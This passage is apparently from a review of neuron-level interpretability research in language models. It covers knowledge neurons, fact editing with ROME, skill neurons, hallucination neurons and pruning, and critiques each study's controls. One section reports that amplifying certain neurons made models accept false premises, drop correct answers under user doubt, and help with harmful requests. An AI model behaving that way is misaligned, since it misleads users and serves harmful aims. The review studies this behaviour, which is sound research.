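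The method is not always wrong to miss a neuron, since training may have changed the neuron's output vector without the model making much use of it. The set-up is also artificial, because ordinary training does not confine a sentence to a random thousandth of the neurons. A method that works here could still do worse on facts that a model learned through ordinary training.

### Does the answer change?

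In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues applied Dai and colleagues' procedure to grammar. They used sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", in which "those" has to agree with a plural noun, and searched BERT for neurons that support the right determiner. The search returned the same neuron, in one of the top layers, for all the pairs with "these" or "those", but never for "this" or "that".

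Suppressing the neuron lowered the probability of plural words in general, including "two", "both" and "several", which were not used in the search. It also raised the probability of most singular words. By the standards of the Dublin experiment, this is a neuron for the plural. But BERT still preferred the right determiner in 94.8 per cent of the test sentences after the edit, down from 100 per cent. In three related tests the fall was between 2.0 and 2.7 percentage points. Niu and colleagues cite an evaluation by Yao and colleagues in which the success rate of editing facts through knowledge neurons ranged from 1.66 to 47.86 per cent, depending on the model and the set of facts.

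The plural neuron does not follow the grammatical rule exactly, either. Suppressing it also made "scattered" less likely, although the word can correctly modify a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting". "Scattered" occurs more often with plurals. Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward neurons hold "token expression patterns", meaning which words tend to go together, rather than knowledge.

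The existence of grammar neurons undermines the inference that the neurons this search finds for a fact store that fact. TheSearch procedure adjusts its threshold until it finds a few neurons, so it will find some for almost any regular prediction, whether or not the prediction depends on a fact. Grammar neurons are not in themselves evidence against fact neurons, because a model could have both.

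Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Localization*, added the comparison with random neurons that Dai and colleagues' suppression test lacked. They counted how often the probability of the correct answer moved in the expected direction in GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. Doubling the activations of the located neurons raised the probability for 85.1 per cent of the questions, compared with 72.3 per cent for random neurons. Setting the activations to zero lowered it for 72.4 per cent of the questions with the located neurons and 82.6 per cent with random ones. Huang and colleagues take this to mean that the test cannot confirm that the located neurons store the fact.

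That conclusion is too strong, because the count ignores the size of the change. A random neuron that lowers the probability by a thousandth counts as much as a located one that halves it. Yu and Ananiadou measured the size and found that their few hundred top-ranked units mattered far more than random ones. Their result also suggests that changing the two to five neurons in Niu and colleagues' work may fail to overturn an answer because those neurons are only a small part of what supports it. A neuron can help to express a fact without being its only store, but accepting this explanation means giving up the idea that the fact is in those two to five neurons.

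### Do other facts survive?

Chang and colleagues also tested text that models had memorised in ordinary training. They collected 505 passages for each of two Pythia models where the model, given the first 32 tokens, could produce the next 48 almost word for word. They found 105 such passages for GPT-2 XL, including quotations from Churchill, the digits of pi and the text of a common software licence. They located neurons for one passage at a time, switched them off, and checked whether the model forgot that passage and still remembered the others.

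Switching neurons off is a better test than retraining them, because retraining can succeed even in unrelated neurons, as Pan and colleagues' edits showed. Switching them off can only remove something, so if the passage disappears, the neurons must have contributed to it.

Switching off the 0.5 per cent of neurons that Hard Concrete selected in Pythia-6.9B made the model forget 57.7 per cent of the tokens in the target passage. However, none of the five methods could erase a passage without also harming the model's memory of others. The neurons matter for the target passage but are not specific to it, as Bayazit and colleagues also found when they removed whole neurons.

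This result is only a problem for the idea that each fact has its own neurons. If a model knows more facts than it has neurons, many neurons must serve several facts, but a fact could still depend on a particular combination of them. A memorised passage is also not quite the same as a fact. Reciting 48 tokens requires 48 correct predictions in a row. Many of these are predictions of ordinary words that also appear in other passages, so some overlap between passages is to be expected.

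### Do different wordings lead to the same neurons?

Dai and colleagues kept only neurons that scored highly for a large enough share of a fact's phrasings. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Localization*, instead located neurons for each phrasing separately and measured how well the results agreed. For a fact with k phrasings, where Nᵢ is the set of neurons found for phrasing i, they define a consistency score:

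$$\mathrm{CS}=\frac{\big|\{n:\ n\text{ belongs to more than one }N_i\}\big|}{\big|N_1\cup\dots\cup N_k\big|}$$

If eight phrasings led to 20 different neurons, and three of these turned up for more than one phrasing, the score would be 3/20, or 0.15. The measure is lenient because a neuron counts as shared even if it appears for only two of the eight phrasings.

Chen and colleagues called a fact inconsistent if its score fell below a cut-off, and repeated the analysis with three localisation methods. With a fixed cut-off, 42 per cent of the facts were inconsistent under all three methods in GPT-2, 55 per cent in Llama-2-7B and 77 per cent in Llama-3-8B. With a cut-off computed from the distribution of scores, the figures were 53, 70 and 70 per cent.

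These shares depend on the threshold that separates consistent from inconsistent facts, so the scores themselves are more informative. In Llama-3-8B, with Dai and colleagues' method and the fixed cut-off, the inconsistent facts had an average score of 0.03, and even the consistent ones averaged only 0.16. The average over all facts was about 0.05, which means that for a typical fact only about one neuron in twenty turned up for more than one phrasing.

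Huang and colleagues found much better agreement between phrasings in GPT-J. They took 1,000 facts in five phrasings each, four of them written by GPT-4o, and located an average of 15.3 neurons per phrasing. The paper gives two figures for the overlap between the neurons found for two phrasings of a fact, 27.5 per cent in the introduction and 37.3 per cent in the results. Huang and colleagues consider even the higher figure too low for a method meant to locate a fact. But two random sets of 15 neurons, in a model with hundreds of thousands, would almost never share any, so an overlap of a quarter or a third suggests a common core plus neurons that depend on the wording. The two teams used different models, thresholds and measures, any of which may explain the gap between their results.

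The disagreement between phrasings has practical consequences. When Chen and colleagues erased the neurons for one phrasing by setting their weights to zero, the results in Llama-3-8B were as follows:

| Facts | Neurons erased | Original phrasing erased (%) | Other phrasings erased (%) | Unrelated questions unaffected (%) | Rise in perplexity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | for one phrasing | 28 | 30 | 83 | 4 |
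| Inconsistent | for one phrasing | 34 | 4 | 90 | 5 |
| Inconsistent | for all phrasings together | 36 | 40 | 50 | 105 |
| Inconsistent | high-scoring and stable across phrasings | 34 | 30 | 88 | 9 |

For inconsistent facts, erasing the neurons of one phrasing barely affected the others. Erasing the neurons of every phrasing worked better but doubled the model's perplexity. Removing more neurons tends to do more harm whatever those neurons do, and the researchers did not test a random set of the same size, so the damage need not mean that the fact is spread widely.

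The last row offers some support for the older view. Here the researchers scored each neuron by its average over the phrasings, minus a penalty for varying between them:

$$\mathrm{CAS}=\beta_1\mu-\beta_2\sigma$$

The constants β₁ and β₂ set the balance between the average μ and the spread σ. Using neurons chosen this way erased the fact for 30 per cent of the other phrasings, with little damage elsewhere. So facts classed as inconsistent often do share some neurons across phrasings, but the usual method fails to identify them. However, the researchers seem to have chosen the neurons using the same phrasings they tested, so the figure might be lower for new phrasings.

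Chen and colleagues propose a "query localisation" hypothesis, in which each phrasing of a question has its own neurons, rather than the fact having a fixed location, and attention selects which neurons become active. To test the role of attention, they suppressed the attention scores that were highest for a question. The activations of that question's knowledge neurons fell, as did the probability of the answer, while the activations of neurons for other phrasings and of random neurons changed little.

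This fits the idea of selection, but it also fits a simpler account. Attention brings in the information from earlier tokens that the feed-forward neurons respond to, so blocking most of the information about the subject should make the neurons that respond to it less active, whether or not attention "selects" anything. The experiment does show that the neurons cannot produce the answer by themselves, and that a search confined to feed-forward blocks misses part of the mechanism.

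Chen and colleagues see their hypothesis as extending the knowledge-neuron theory, and argue that neurons are the most natural unit to study and the easiest to test. However, *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) reports that features influence the expression of facts more strongly than neurons do. These features are extracted by a separate network from the activations of many neurons.

### Does an edit reach what follows from the fact?

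Niu and colleagues used ROME, an editing method by Meng and colleagues, to change the capital of Canada to Rome in GPT-2 XL. The edited model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy", and "Ottawa is the capital of" with a phrase about Canada's federalist system. A person who learned that Canada had moved its capital to Rome would also know that Rome was the capital of Canada.

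Edits also failed to carry over reliably to synonyms. After an edit from "dentist" to "lawyer", the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still a dentist for tooth pain. Niu and colleagues also used ROME to change "the authors near the taxi drivers are" to "is". The error then appeared in other sentences about the authors, but sentences about the pilots kept the plural verb. On the exact prompts that were edited, ROME succeeded in more than 96 per cent of cases in both GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B, so failed edits alone don't explain these results. Scores for reversed statements and synonyms were much lower.

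Yao and colleagues, whom Niu and colleagues cite, had already found a weaker form of the problem. If an edit changes the university that someone attended from Trinity College to Harvard, the model's answer about where that person spent their student years should also change from Dublin to Boston. Editing methods passed these tests about 50 per cent of the time, compared with about 90 per cent for simple paraphrases.

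These failures are only indirect evidence about where the original fact was. An edit may fail to spread because the method writes the new information badly, even if it writes in the right place. The model may also have learned to go from Canada to Ottawa and from Ottawa to Canada as two separate associations, each with its own neurons, which would be a bigger problem for the idea of a stored fact. What a person would call one fact would then be several in the model, and the neurons for "The capital of Canada is" would hold only one of them.

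### Can other parts of the model do the same work?

Hase and colleagues tested whether editing works best in the layer where causal tracing places a fact. They separately traced each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew. Meng and colleagues had chosen layers near the middle from averages, but many individual facts had their strongest traces in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that editing methods use.

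The researchers then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers, and scored the edit by how much of the possible increase in probability it achieved:

$$\text{rewrite score}=\frac{p_{\text{after}}(\text{false answer})-p_{\text{before}}(\text{false answer})}{1-p_{\text{before}}(\text{false answer})}$$

Facts with a strong trace in a layer were not generally easier to edit there, although they should be if editing works best where the fact is stored. In layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between trace strength and editing success was slightly negative, at −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent.

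Those percentages are less dramatic than they look, because nearly all the edits succeeded and left little variation for tracing to explain. ROME had an average rewrite score of 99 per cent in layer 6 and above 96 per cent in every layer tested except the last. The poor result in the last layer probably accounts for most of what the choice of layer explains. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing the true answer, for which one would most expect the location to matter. In those experiments the choice of layer explained much less, 58.5 per cent on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the researchers trained the model to give the true answer despite noise in the subject, which is almost the same task as tracing.

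Hase and colleagues' explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." The residual stream builds up information over many layers, so a strong enough edit in one layer can override what others have contributed. In their view, causal tracing still shows where the model carries information as it reads the prompt, but not where one can best intervene. A successful edit therefore cannot confirm a localisation. Huang and colleagues likewise found that ROME worked about equally well in many layers of GPT-J.

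These experiments show that a new answer can go in many places. Work on "degenerate" knowledge neurons directly addresses a separate question, whether the old answer was already in several places. Chen, Cao and colleagues introduced the idea in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023), before their work on query localisation. They describe a fact with ten knowledge neurons. Suppressing neurons 1 and 2 has no clear effect, and neither does suppressing neurons 3, 4 and 5, but suppressing all five makes the model lose the answer. Either group can therefore carry the fact if the other is gone. They call this degeneracy, a term from biology for different structures that can perform the same function.

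Testing every subset of n neurons would take 2ⁿ experiments, so the 2023 method only looked for pairs. It set aside the neurons whose removal made little difference and then removed them two at a time. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, replaced this with a method that allows groups of any size:

1. Find the fact's knowledge neurons with integrated gradients.
2. Define a distance between neurons in adjacent layers as one divided by the size of the weight that connects them, and find the shortest path between neurons further apart.
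3. Raise a distance threshold from zero, so that close neurons join into groups, and keep the groups that stay the same over a wide range of thresholds.
4. Keep only the groups that can maintain the probability of the answer when they are active.

The distance in the second step is a simplification, because feed-forward neurons in different layers interact through the residual stream and have no direct weight between them. The evidence for degeneracy therefore has to come from suppressing the groups, not from the method used to find them.

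In an earlier version of *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) found that suppressing some but not all of a fact's neuron groups in GPT-2 lowered the probability of the answer by 9.32 per cent on average. Suppressing all of them lowered it by 55.60 per cent. Suppressing both neurons in the pairs found by the 2023 method lowered it by only 0.9 per cent. In the 2025 version, which also covers Llama-2-7B, the probability generally fell by less than 20 per cent while one group remained and by about 40 to 60 per cent when none did.

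Suppressing only some of the groups has little effect, partly because the last step of the method selects groups that can maintain the answer. The jump in effect when every group is suppressed is more informative, because that step doesn't guarantee it. Even then, the answer in GPT-2 kept about 44 per cent of its original probability on average, so other parts of the model must also support it.

Degenerate neurons look redundant when tested on a single fact, but deleting them may not be safe. In Chen and colleagues' example, two groups store the same fact, but one also helps to store the capital of China and the other the capital of the United States. Deleting either group could leave the shared fact mostly intact, but the model might then lose the capital that group helps to store.

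Chen and colleagues also offer evidence that these neurons matter when a model learns. They located degenerate neurons for facts dated 2018, then fine-tuned the whole model on false answers to the 2019 versions. The neurons whose weights changed most overlapped with the degenerate neurons by 80 per cent in GPT-2 and 82 per cent in Llama-2-7B, compared with 3 per cent and 0.6 per cent for random neurons. Some of this overlap would occur anyway, because the gradient for a neuron's output vector is proportional to its activation, so training changes active neurons more, and the scores used to find knowledge neurons also increase with activation.

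In all these experiments the rest of the network keeps running, so a group of neurons that "can carry the fact" does so with a great deal of help from other components. A stricter test keeps only the located part. Huang and colleagues did this with a method that traces a chain of attention heads and feed-forward blocks for each fact. The chain alone ranked the correct answer first in only 12.3 per cent of cases. In those cases, it contained on average 2.6 per cent of GPT-J's parameters, or about 160 million weights.

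From this and their other tests, Huang and colleagues conclude that individual facts cannot be localised, and that only what the examples in a dataset have in common can be. Their evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that the three methods they tested do not isolate a fact in GPT-J. A method that located half of the neurons Chang and colleagues had trained could still fail Huang and colleagues' tests, because a model that has learned a fact from many different sentences may not store it in any single place.

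## Are there neurons for whole skills and behaviours?

Huang and colleagues argue that capabilities such as mathematics can be localised even though individual facts cannot. Other researchers have looked for the neurons behind skills such as judging sentiment, and behaviours such as inventing false answers. Some report finding "safety neurons", which they think are responsible for much of a model's safe behaviour.

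Researchers can't score neurons for a skill such as arithmetic against a single right answer, as they can for a fact, because the answer depends on the sum. They instead either average importance scores over a whole dataset or compare neurons' activations on two kinds of text, such as favourable and unfavourable reviews. Averaging also picks up whatever else the examples have in common, including their format. Comparing finds neurons whose activations differ between the two kinds of text, but the difference may be a by-product of what the model is doing and not its cause.

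### Skill neurons

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, compared activations in RoBERTa-base, a 2019 relative of BERT. They placed a few extra vectors, known as soft prompts, in front of each text and trained only those vectors, so the model's own weights stayed as they were. They then read each neuron's activation at the position of a soft prompt. In a task with two labels, an activation above the neuron's average counted as a vote for one label, and an activation below it as a vote for the other. If the votes are right with accuracy Acc, the neuron's score is:

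$$\mathrm{Pred}=\max(\mathrm{Acc},\,1-\mathrm{Acc})$$

A neuron whose predictions are reliably wrong therefore scores as highly as one whose predictions are reliably right. Wang and colleagues called the neurons with the highest scores "skill neurons".

On short film reviews, the best single neuron identified the sentiment correctly 91.6 per cent of the time, almost as often as the whole model (91.8 per cent). On tweets, which had three possible labels, a small classifier that used only the top neurons was right 56.0 per cent of the time, compared with 70.0 per cent for the whole model.

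A neuron can predict the label this well without helping to work it out. Earlier layers may already have determined whether the review is favourable, and the neuron may only respond to the result. Training the soft prompts makes this more likely, because it gathers information about the label at the positions the researchers examine. Much of the signal must still come from the model's original training, because with random, untrained prompts the best neurons reached 78.1 per cent accuracy on the film reviews, compared with 52.8 per cent in a model with random weights.

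To test whether the model uses these neurons, Wang and colleagues added random noise to their activations. Accuracy on tweets fell much faster when they disturbed the top skill neurons first than when they disturbed neurons in random order. Disturbing neurons in order of their scores on film reviews also reduced accuracy on tweets more than random order did, which suggests that the neurons serve sentiment in general rather than one dataset. The neurons also don't seem to depend on particular answer words. When the researchers replaced the label words with random ones, the neurons' rankings hardly changed (an average correlation of 0.87).

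In another experiment, on nine of the model's twelve layers, Wang and colleagues let only the top 2 per cent of neurons respond to the text and fixed the rest at their average activations. Accuracy on film reviews fell from 91.8 to 89.3 per cent. On a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, it fell from 76.8 to 70.0 per cent. They did not compare this with a random 2 per cent of neurons, so it is hard to say how much the ranking contributed. These results all come from one small model that sorts English texts into categories, and they left open whether other models have such neurons.

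### Commonality neurons

Huang and colleagues took the averaging approach. They started from the score that Dai and colleagues had used for facts, computed it for every token of the right answer, and averaged it over the answer and over all the examples in a dataset:

$$\mathrm{Score}_i=\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{m=1}^{|y|}\mathrm{Attr}_i(y_m)\Big]$$

Here x is a question, y is its answer and yₘ is the answer's m-th token. A neuron counts as a "commonality neuron" if its score differs from the average score by more than six times the variance of the scores. The score can be above or below the average, so the set can include neurons that make the right answer less likely.

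In the best-known result, Huang and colleagues split 1,600 school maths problems from GSM8K into two subsets and located neurons in Llama-2-7B separately for each. Each set contained about 0.14 per cent of the model's neurons, or roughly 490. The overlap, measured as the share of each set that also appeared in the other, was 96.42 per cent. Across three models and five datasets, it ranged from 83.62 to 98.32 per cent.

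The 96 per cent overlap measures how well the result repeats on similar data. Two averages over hundreds of examples from the same source should agree closely whatever the neurons do, and the overlap did rise as the researchers added more examples. Huang and colleagues compare this figure with the 37 per cent overlap for rewordings of a single fact, which is misleading because the 37 per cent did not come from such averaging. A high overlap also does not show whether the neurons are for mathematics, because the two subsets share question format and answer style as well.

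Tests on other datasets are more useful here. The GSM8K neurons overlapped by 92 per cent with those for MetaMath, another maths collection, but MetaMath consists partly of rewritten GSM8K problems. The neurons for two sentiment tasks, Emotion and IMDB film reviews, overlapped by only 43 per cent, hardly more than each overlapped with the maths neurons (40 and 42 per cent).

Huang and colleagues also changed the located neurons in Llama-2-7B, either by fine-tuning them or by setting them to zero, and tested the model on all five datasets. The table gives the change in score, in points:

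| Neurons located on | What was done to them | GSM8K | MetaMath | Emotion | IMDB | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | fine-tuned | +25 | +22 | −4.1 | +10 | +12 |
| Emotion | fine-tuned | +24 | +25 | +26 | +35 | +12 |
| Code | fine-tuned | 0 | 0 | −2.2 | −1.9 | +15 |
| GSM8K | set to zero | 0 | 0 | −16 | −37 | −4.2 |
| Emotion | set to zero | 0 | +0.05 | −14 | −36 | −5.8 |
| Code | set to zero | 0 | +0.15 | −16 | −2.6 | −8 |

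Fine-tuning the emotion neurons improved the maths scores about as much as fine-tuning the maths neurons did. The most likely reason is that neither made the model better at mathematics. Llama-2-7B started at 0.00 per cent on GSM8K, and Huang and colleagues mention multiple choice among the abilities the task requires. If the questions had four options, a model that had learned to answer in the right format would score about 25 per cent by guessing.

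The erasure test is also uninformative for mathematics, because the model's score started at zero and could not fall. On the emotion task, erasing the maths neurons lowered the score slightly more than erasing the emotion neurons did. Erasing the same number of random neurons lowered it by only 0.13 points, so the located neurons clearly matter to the model, but they do not seem to be specific to the skills they are named after.

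### Neurons that score highly on everything

A search can deal with this problem by penalising neurons that turn up for every question. Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025) did this with Llama-2-7B in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, using questions on school subjects, such as biology and physics, and factual questions in six languages. They made every question multiple choice, so that the model only had to produce a letter, and shuffled the options so that a neuron could not score well simply by promoting one particular letter.

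The first part of their score again follows Dai and colleagues. They then multiply it by a second term, which depends on how many of the questions C have neuron i among their high scorers:

$$\mathrm{ica}_i=\log\frac{|C|}{|\{c\in C: i\in c\}|+1}$$

Search engines use much the same formula to give less weight to words that appear in every document. With 552 questions, a neuron that appears for just one gets a factor of 5.6, and a neuron that appears for half of them gets 0.69. The researchers remove "common neurons", those that appear for more than 30 per cent of the questions, altogether. This leaves an average of 12 to 17 neurons per question.

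The common neurons are mostly in the top layer. One promotes words such as "in", "and" and "to", another the names of months, and others punctuation or the option letters. They really do help the model to produce its answer, which is why they score highly, but they would help with an answer on any subject. Some of the overlap between Huang and colleagues' maths and emotion neurons may have the same origin, since their method has no such filter. (A few neurons are so important that the whole model breaks without them, and these too could appear in any search.)

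To see whether the remaining neurons are specific, Chen and colleagues divided the change in the answer's probability for the question itself by the change for questions from unrelated fields. A ratio of 1 means the neurons affect both equally. When they switched the neurons off, the ratios were as follows:

| Neurons switched off | School subjects | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.55 | 1.0 |
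| Most active | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Knowledge neurons | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Query-relevant, with common neurons left in | 1.8 | 8.5 |
| Query-relevant | 5.6 | 36.0 |

Removing the common neurons made a big difference, and the final selection was much better than random neurons at changing the model's answers. However, the test compares a question with questions from other fields, so it does not show that the neurons for one biology question matter for another, which one would expect of "biology neurons". Chen and colleagues came closer to showing this in a separate experiment, where they predicted the right answers to new questions from the activity of a subject's neurons alone. This worked for 96 per cent of the questions in biology, 67 per cent in chemistry and 89 per cent in geography, about as often as the model itself was right. As with skill neurons, though, the model does not necessarily depend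 on the neurons that predict the answer.

Chen and colleagues also drew maps of the model, with layers along one axis and the neurons in each layer along the other. Neurons for the school subjects formed visible regions in the middle layers, while neurons for languages were more scattered. The researchers liken these regions to functional areas of the brain, but the comparison holds only along the layer axis, because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. One could shuffle them, along with their weights, without changing anything the model does.

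### How much of the damage would random neurons do?

In *Soft Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) give a good example of what a random control adds. Their paper is mainly about a method for finding better answers to reasoning problems, but they also looked for the neurons behind correct reasoning in a Llama model. For each problem, they had the model write many answers and sorted them into correct and incorrect ones. They took the quarter of neurons that were active most often, ranked them by how much more active they were in the correct answers, and kept the top fifth, leaving 5 per cent of all neurons. That would be about 23,000 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B.

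Masking these neurons reduced accuracy from 62.14 to 13.27 per cent, while masking the same number of random neurons reduced it to 41.89 per cent. The model would thus have lost about 20 of the 49 points with almost any 5 per cent of its neurons masked. Only the other 29 can be credited to the selection and count as evidence that these neurons carry out the reasoning.

Even that may be too much to conclude. The chosen neurons all came from the most active quarter, while the random ones could come from anywhere, and silencing highly active neurons probably does more harm whatever their function. A fairer control would draw random neurons from the same quarter and the same layers. Zhu and colleagues also chose their neurons separately for each problem, by comparing answers that contain the right number with answers that contain a wrong one. Some of these neurons may therefore simply promote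 the right number rather than support reasoning as a skill.

### Hallucination neurons

A hallucination is an answer that sounds plausible but is false. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, report that a tiny share of a model's neurons can predict when it is about to hallucinate. They asked each model trivia questions ten times over and kept 1,000 that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly. At the words that gave the actual answer, they measured what share of the feed-forward block's output came from each neuron:

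$$c_i=\frac{\lVert a_i\,d_i\rVert}{\big\lVert\sum_j a_j\,d_j\big\rVert}$$

They then trained a classifier to tell hallucinations from everything else, with a penalty on the weights θᵢ that it gave to the neurons:

$$\mathcal L=-\sum_s\log p(y_s\mid c_s)+\lambda\sum_i|\theta_i|$$

Here yₛ is the correct label for example s. The penalty on absolute values, called an L1 penalty, sets most of the weights to exactly zero. The hallucination neurons, or H-neurons, are those left with a positive weight. They made up between 0.001 and 0.035 per cent of the neurons in six models. Llama-3.1-8B had about nine of them.

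On new trivia answers, the classifiers were right 70.1 to 83.6 per cent of the time, compared with 56.1 to 68.4 per cent for classifiers built on the same number of random neurons. They also worked on biomedical questions and, except in Llama-3.1-8B, on questions about things that do not exist. In that model, accuracy on questions about non-existent things was 43.1 per cent, lower than with random neurons.

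Gao and colleagues also multiplied the activations of these neurons by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept a false premise, such as that cats have feathers, to believe a misleading text, to abandon a right answer when the user doubted it, and to help with harmful requests. The researchers conclude that the neurons encode "over-compliance", a tendency to give users what they ask for even at the expense of truth. This is the paper's most interesting claim but also its least secure, because the main results don't include a comparison with random neurons scaled in the same way. Tripling the activations of other neurons might also make a model worse at resisting false premises, misleading texts and pressure from users.

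### Five checks

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B. They used questions from TriviaQA (general knowledge), BioASQ (biomedicine) and NQ-Open (questions from the web), and could again predict hallucinations. In Gemma, the classifier scored a hallucination higher than a correct answer 81 per cent of the time on TriviaQA, 97 per cent on BioASQ and 63 per cent on NQ-Open (AUROCs of 0.81, 0.97 and 0.63). Guessing would give 50 per cent.

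Cavus and colleagues then used five checks to test whether the selected neurons are the only ones that would work. Three compare sets of neurons, and two of those three use Jaccard similarity, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

| Check | Sign of a problem | Result in Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated stand-ins | More than about 30% of the selected neurons have a correlation above 0.7 with an unselected one | 19 of 22 neurons (86%) |
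| Stability when the training data are resampled | Average similarity below 0.7 | TriviaQA 0.47, BioASQ 0.69, NQ-Open 0.45 |
| Sparse against dense selection | Less than 50% of the neurons are also at the top of a dense ranking | TriviaQA 10%, BioASQ 25%, NQ-Open 0% |
| Matched control | Switching the neurons off has no significant effect (p < 0.05), or no more than random neurons from the same layers | Accuracy fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, and to 48.2% with random neurons |
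| Overlap across datasets and models | Average similarity at or near zero | 0.29, 0.08 and 0 between datasets; 0.23 between Gemma and MedGemma |

The L1 penalty can make a classifier select one neuron as a stand-in for another. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation, and the classifier needs a total weight of 1 on them. It can put all the weight on the first, all on the second, or half on each, and the penalty is 1 every time. Small chance variations in the data can then determine which neuron it selects. A dense classifier uses an L2 penalty, which adds up the squares of the weights. The penalty is 0.5 for an even split and higher for an uneven one, so the classifier spreads the weight over both neurons. This is why Cavus and colleagues compare the two selections. However, where many neurons are correlated, a dense classifier divides the weight among them and each one drops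 down the ranking. The poor agreement with the dense ranking therefore largely follows from the correlations, so the two checks are not independent.

The stability results are less bad than they look against the threshold. A similarity of 0.47 between two sets of ten means they share about six neurons, out of the 348,160 the classifier could have chosen. Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that the cut-offs are rules of thumb. They still seem right in their main conclusion that the search finds useful representatives of larger groups of neurons, and that a different sample of questions would have produced partly different ones.

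The overlap between datasets supports the same conclusion. TriviaQA and BioASQ had four neurons in common. BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none, yet the classifier trained on NQ-Open had an AUROC of 0.81 on BioASQ. More than one set of neurons must therefore carry information about hallucination.

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, found much weaker transfer in five models with three to eight billion parameters. The average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 between domains. The weaker transfer is probably due to their choice of tasks, which included judging the sentiment of financial news, making moral judgements and spotting vulnerabilities in code. They counted any wrong answer as a hallucination, but misjudging whether code is vulnerable has little in common with inventing a date of birth, so there is no strong reason to expect the same neurons to predict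 both.

Cavus and colleagues are too quick to regard the claim that these neurons cause hallucinations as confirmed. They base this on a significant change in accuracy when the neurons were switched off, but their significance test compares the altered model with the intact one. The most important check is the comparison with the matched control, in which random neurons were switched off. In Gemma, switching off the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, and switching off random ones lowered it by 1.4. In MedGemma, switching off the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, while switching off random ones raised it by 1.8.

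Switching off the neurons also reduced the number of right answers, when it should have increased it if the neurons made the model hallucinate. This may be because Cavus and colleagues also included neurons with negative weights, which are associated with correct answers. They measured accuracy on questions rather than the compliant behaviour that Gao and colleagues had measured, so the claim about over-compliance has not been tested against matched random neurons.

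*Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) reports a similar result for medical questions. Changing the selected neurons moved the model's output by only 0.0042 more than changing random ones (95 per cent confidence interval −0.0002 to 0.0096). Changing neurons that were better at detecting hallucinations did not have a larger effect. The paper leaves open whether changing several layers or a whole circuit at once would work better.

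An intervention could have a much larger effect than the random control simply because it damages the model in general. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026), which looks for the neurons behind invented references, includes a simple check for this. The model had to write its references in a fixed computer-readable format, and it still did so in all cases with the selected neurons switched off and in 97 per cent of cases with random ones switched off. Cavus and colleagues did not test general ability, and they say such damage could explain their own result.

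## How many neurons can be removed before a task suffers?

When Zhu and colleagues masked a random 5 per cent of a Llama model's neurons as a control, its accuracy on reasoning problems fell by about 20 points. Yet Tigges and colleagues switched off 92.2 per cent of the neuron activations they ranked in a Qwen model, and its loss hardly rose. Much of this difference arises because Zhu and colleagues kept the same neurons off for a whole problem, while Tigges and colleagues updated their choice of activations to switch off as the text went on.

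### Deleting and skipping

Deleting a neuron removes it for every text, while skipping it leaves it out on one token but keeps it available for the next. Suppose a layer has 100 neurons and there are 12 kinds of token, each of which needs a separate set of 8 neurons. The model can skip 92 neurons on any one token, but it uses 96 across all 12 kinds, so one can delete only 4.

More generally, let N be the number of neurons in the layer and Sₜ the set that token t needs:

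$$\text{can skip}=1-\frac{\text{average of }|S_t|}{N},\qquad \text{can delete}=1-\frac{|S_1\cup S_2\cup\dots|}{N}$$

The share of neurons researchers can delete for a whole text is never larger than the share a model can skip for any one token, and it shrinks as the text becomes more varied. The two are equal only if every token needs the same neurons. If each token needed a random 8 of 100 neurons, the chance that none of 50 tokens needed a given neuron would be 0.92⁵⁰, or about 1.5 per cent, so almost no neurons could be deleted for even a paragraph of text. Real text is less extreme, because the tokens in a passage share a topic and a narrow task may never use some neurons. Real neurons also don't divide neatly into needed and unneeded, so every figure depends on how much damage the researcher will accept.

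Deleting neurons makes a model smaller, but skipping them on individual tokens saves no memory. Skipping saves computation only if a program can predict which activations will be weak before computing them. An experiment that computes every activation and then drops the weak ones shows that the model could do without them on that token, but doesn't make the model faster.

### Deleting neurons for good

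*Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 study of the language models BERT and XLNet, by Dalvi and colleagues, for the finding that at least 92 per cent of neurons are unnecessary for a given task. The neurons in that finding are coordinates of the layers' outputs, tested with newly trained classifiers, so the figure provides little evidence of how many hidden units one can delete from a running model.

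The silent neurons that Voita and colleagues found in OPT are better candidates for deletion. But gated neurons are rarely silent in this sense, so in most recent models researchers have to delete neurons that do something and see how much performance drops.

Siam and colleagues did this with four Qwen2.5 models, two specialised in mathematics and two in programming, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They ran each model on 800 prompts from its own field and on other prompts from everyday conversation and questions about a passage. Each neuron's score compares its activity on the two kinds of text:

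$$S_i=\frac{\mu_i^{\text{task}}-\mu_i^{\text{other}}}{\sigma_i+10^{-6}}$$

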